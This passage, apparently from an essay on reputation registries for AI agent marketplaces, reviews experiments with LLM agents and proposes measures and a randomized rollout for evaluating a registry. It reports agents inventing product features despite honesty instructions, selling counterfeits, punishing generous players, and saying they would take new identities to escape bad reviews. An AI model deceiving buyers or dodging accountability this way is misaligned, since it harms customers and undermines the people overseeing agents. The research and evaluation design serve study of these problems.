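where *γ* is how much an agent values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. If helping costs $1 and provides $5, *γ* must be at least 0.2. If the game has a known last round, a self-interested agent should never help. It gains nothing from a good name in that round, so nobody helps then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

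The researchers tested eight models, with five runs each. In the game without a known end, the four reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, and cooperated 69% to 100% of the time with it. When the game had a fixed end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, though some of the chat models still helped. The reasoning models behaved roughly as the theory predicts, so deterring them depends on getting the incentives right.

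Gossip also held up fairly well against abuse. Two attackers who praised each other, slandered everyone else and never helped anyone usually ended up worse off than the ordinary agents. But when the researchers replaced written gossip with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. ERC-8004's reviewers, who make up their own tags, have no such agreement.

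### The incentive or the wording

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of what agents respond to. Thirty merchant agents wrote product listings and competed for sales over five or six rounds. Under competitive pressure, they invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even though they had been told to be honest.

The platform could not check the products, so it lowered a seller's reputation according to complaints. The penalty was

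$$P = c(1+\lambda r)\max(0, D-\tau)$$

where *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is an allowance for mistaken complaints, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set the severity. With *τ* at 0.075, a seller with complaints on 5% of its sales loses nothing, while one at 10% pays for the 2.5 points above the allowance. With *λ* at 3.6, the penalty is 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none, because buyers check trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance.

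To separate the penalty from the wording, the researchers compared several versions of the same market with four models.

| What the merchants experienced | Change in the rate of invented features |
|---|---|
| A general note asking them to reflect, but no penalty | Between a 2-point fall and a 4-point rise |
| The penalty added to that note | About zero |
| The penalty, with a note about their falling rating and sales | A fall of 17 to 62 points, compared with the general note alone |

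The penalty alone changed almost nothing. Merchants became more honest only when a note prompted them to consider what might have lowered their rating. Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, because merchants whose ratings never fell did not see the note and kept lying. But when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty, so the wording itself had some effect.

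This is a problem for a registry, which cannot put notes into an agent that someone else runs. The agent's operator can add them, and has a reason to if it is losing sales. Penalties may therefore work on agents mainly through the people who write their instructions, which is another reason to attach penalties to operators.

Wording also matters in other experiments, though by different amounts. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points when payoffs are identical. The estimate covers three models and four games, but is a recalculation from published results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), presenting a game as a community project barely changed one model's average contribution (18.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 18.7), but the reworded version ran only once.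 *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation rose with the payoff in both English and Vietnamese, but often collapsed faster in Vietnamese.

Wording can also affect the agents that exclude others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could vote to exile one another. How readily they did so depended on how scarce the fish were and on one sentence in their instructions.

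### Punishment and new names

Punishment often works on people but has had mixed results with agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Several of the models punished the most generous players most heavily.

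When Gemini agents in the donor game could spend some of their own resources to destroy a partner's, they did so in 14% of encounters and left everyone poorer. Claude agents rarely punished anyone and ended up richer.

Preventing a loss may be easier than punishing whoever caused it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) ran a market of 18 agents for 200 rounds under several rules. In one version, an agent could spend one unit to take three from another. In a second, it could pay one unit to file a complaint, and a guilty defendant lost five. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that a mediator who guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either. Holding a customer's payment until the work is checked can prevent theft in a similar way.

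Some designs include penalties that have never been tested. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) specifies escalating sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, but no agent triggered them in 500 simulated rounds. The reputation system had already reduced the influence of badly behaved agents. An empty blacklist can mean that the threat of being listed deterred bad behaviour, that another mechanism prevented it, or that nobody monitored for it.

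Few experiments let agents escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, where ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. When an interviewer asked the sellers about resetting their identity, 63.4% said they would. But the question was leading, because it told them to imagine that their own fraud had earned them many bad reviews and that a reset would clear these.

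Bad reviews could not reduce sellers' sales either. The buyers had $600 to spend each round and the sellers could offer at most $270 of goods, so everything sold. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6 a unit, against $4 for an honest sale, so a purely self-interested seller would always have cheated. But only about 13% of sales were counterfeit. The instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and the sellers may have believed it.

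Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which a cheated buyer could win by paying $1 to challenge the sale. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a seller who cheats earns an average of $6 − $8*p*, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once *p* is above 25%. Counterfeits fell to about 3% of sales.

These experiments do not answer the central question in Gatta and colleagues' model, which is how expensive a new name must be before agents try to keep the old one. To test this, researchers would need a market where bad ratings reduce sales, and could then charge nothing, $50 or $500 for a new name. They should also use newer models, since those in these experiments are well behind the strongest available in late 2026.

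### What a registry should publish

Operators can use simulations to anticipate mistakes, but they can tell whether a registry works only from its own records. Five measures would be more useful than the number of entries on its list.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-listing rate | Experts re-examine a random sample of listings | Successful appeals leave out operators who never appealed |
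| Time to correction | Days from an operator's first objection until every marketplace has applied the correction | Closed cases leave out the people still waiting |
| Share of bad acts by unlisted agents | Inspectors check random jobs, whoever did them | The share rises if listed agents can no longer get work |
| Return under new names | Testers try to come back after a listing | The registry knows only about the returns it catches |
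| Harm to third parties | Sales lost by innocent operators, and jobs that customers never got finished | People may not know that a listing caused their loss |

The registry should publish forgeries per 1,000 jobs alongside the third measure, because the unlisted share can rise even when forgeries fall. Suppose agents do 100,000 audits in a year and forge 500 of them, and unlisted agents are responsible for 400 of the forgeries. The next year, agents do the same number of audits and forge 300, and unlisted agents are responsible for 285. Forgeries have fallen by 40%, but the unlisted share has risen from 80% to 95%, which would look like failure if published alone.

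To estimate how many listed parties return under new names, the registry could hire 50 testers to rejoin after a mock listing. If it catches 30 of them, it is finding about 60% of returns. If it also catches 90 real returners, the total would be about 150. Experienced cheats probably hide better than testers, so the true total is probably higher.

### A fair comparison

Even good measures cannot show what would have happened without the registry. Staggered introduction can, provided that chance decides who goes first. Suppose 40 marketplaces agree to refuse listed operators. They draw lots, and ten of them start each quarter. In the first quarter, forged audits fall from 12 to 7 per 1,000 jobs in the marketplaces that have started, and from 11 to 10 in those still waiting. The estimated effect is

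$$(7-12)-(10-11) = -4$$

or four fewer forgeries per 1,000 jobs. The waiting marketplaces show how much forgery would have fallen anyway, perhaps because models improved. Without the lottery, the marketplaces with the worst fraud might volunteer first, and their figures might have improved whatever they did. Everyone gets the registry within a year, but the comparison lasts only nine months, because in the last quarter nobody is still waiting.

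Inspectors must check random jobs in the same way in every marketplace, because one that has just joined the scheme may start looking harder for forgeries and would then seem to have more of them.

Excluded operators may also move to the marketplaces that are still waiting. If that pushed the rate there from 11 to 13, the formula would give a fall of seven, even though some of the fraud had only moved. To limit this distortion, marketplaces that share many sellers should start together, and the registry should report total forgeries across all 40. The registry should also treat the experiment as having at most 40 participants, even if they handle millions of jobs, because the lottery assigned marketplaces, not jobs.

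The registry could test warnings separately, as the village lender did. It could show a randomly chosen half of new operators a plain statement of what gets an operator listed, and compare how often the two groups' agents forge reports. If the warning alone prevented most forgeries, the registry could list fewer operators.
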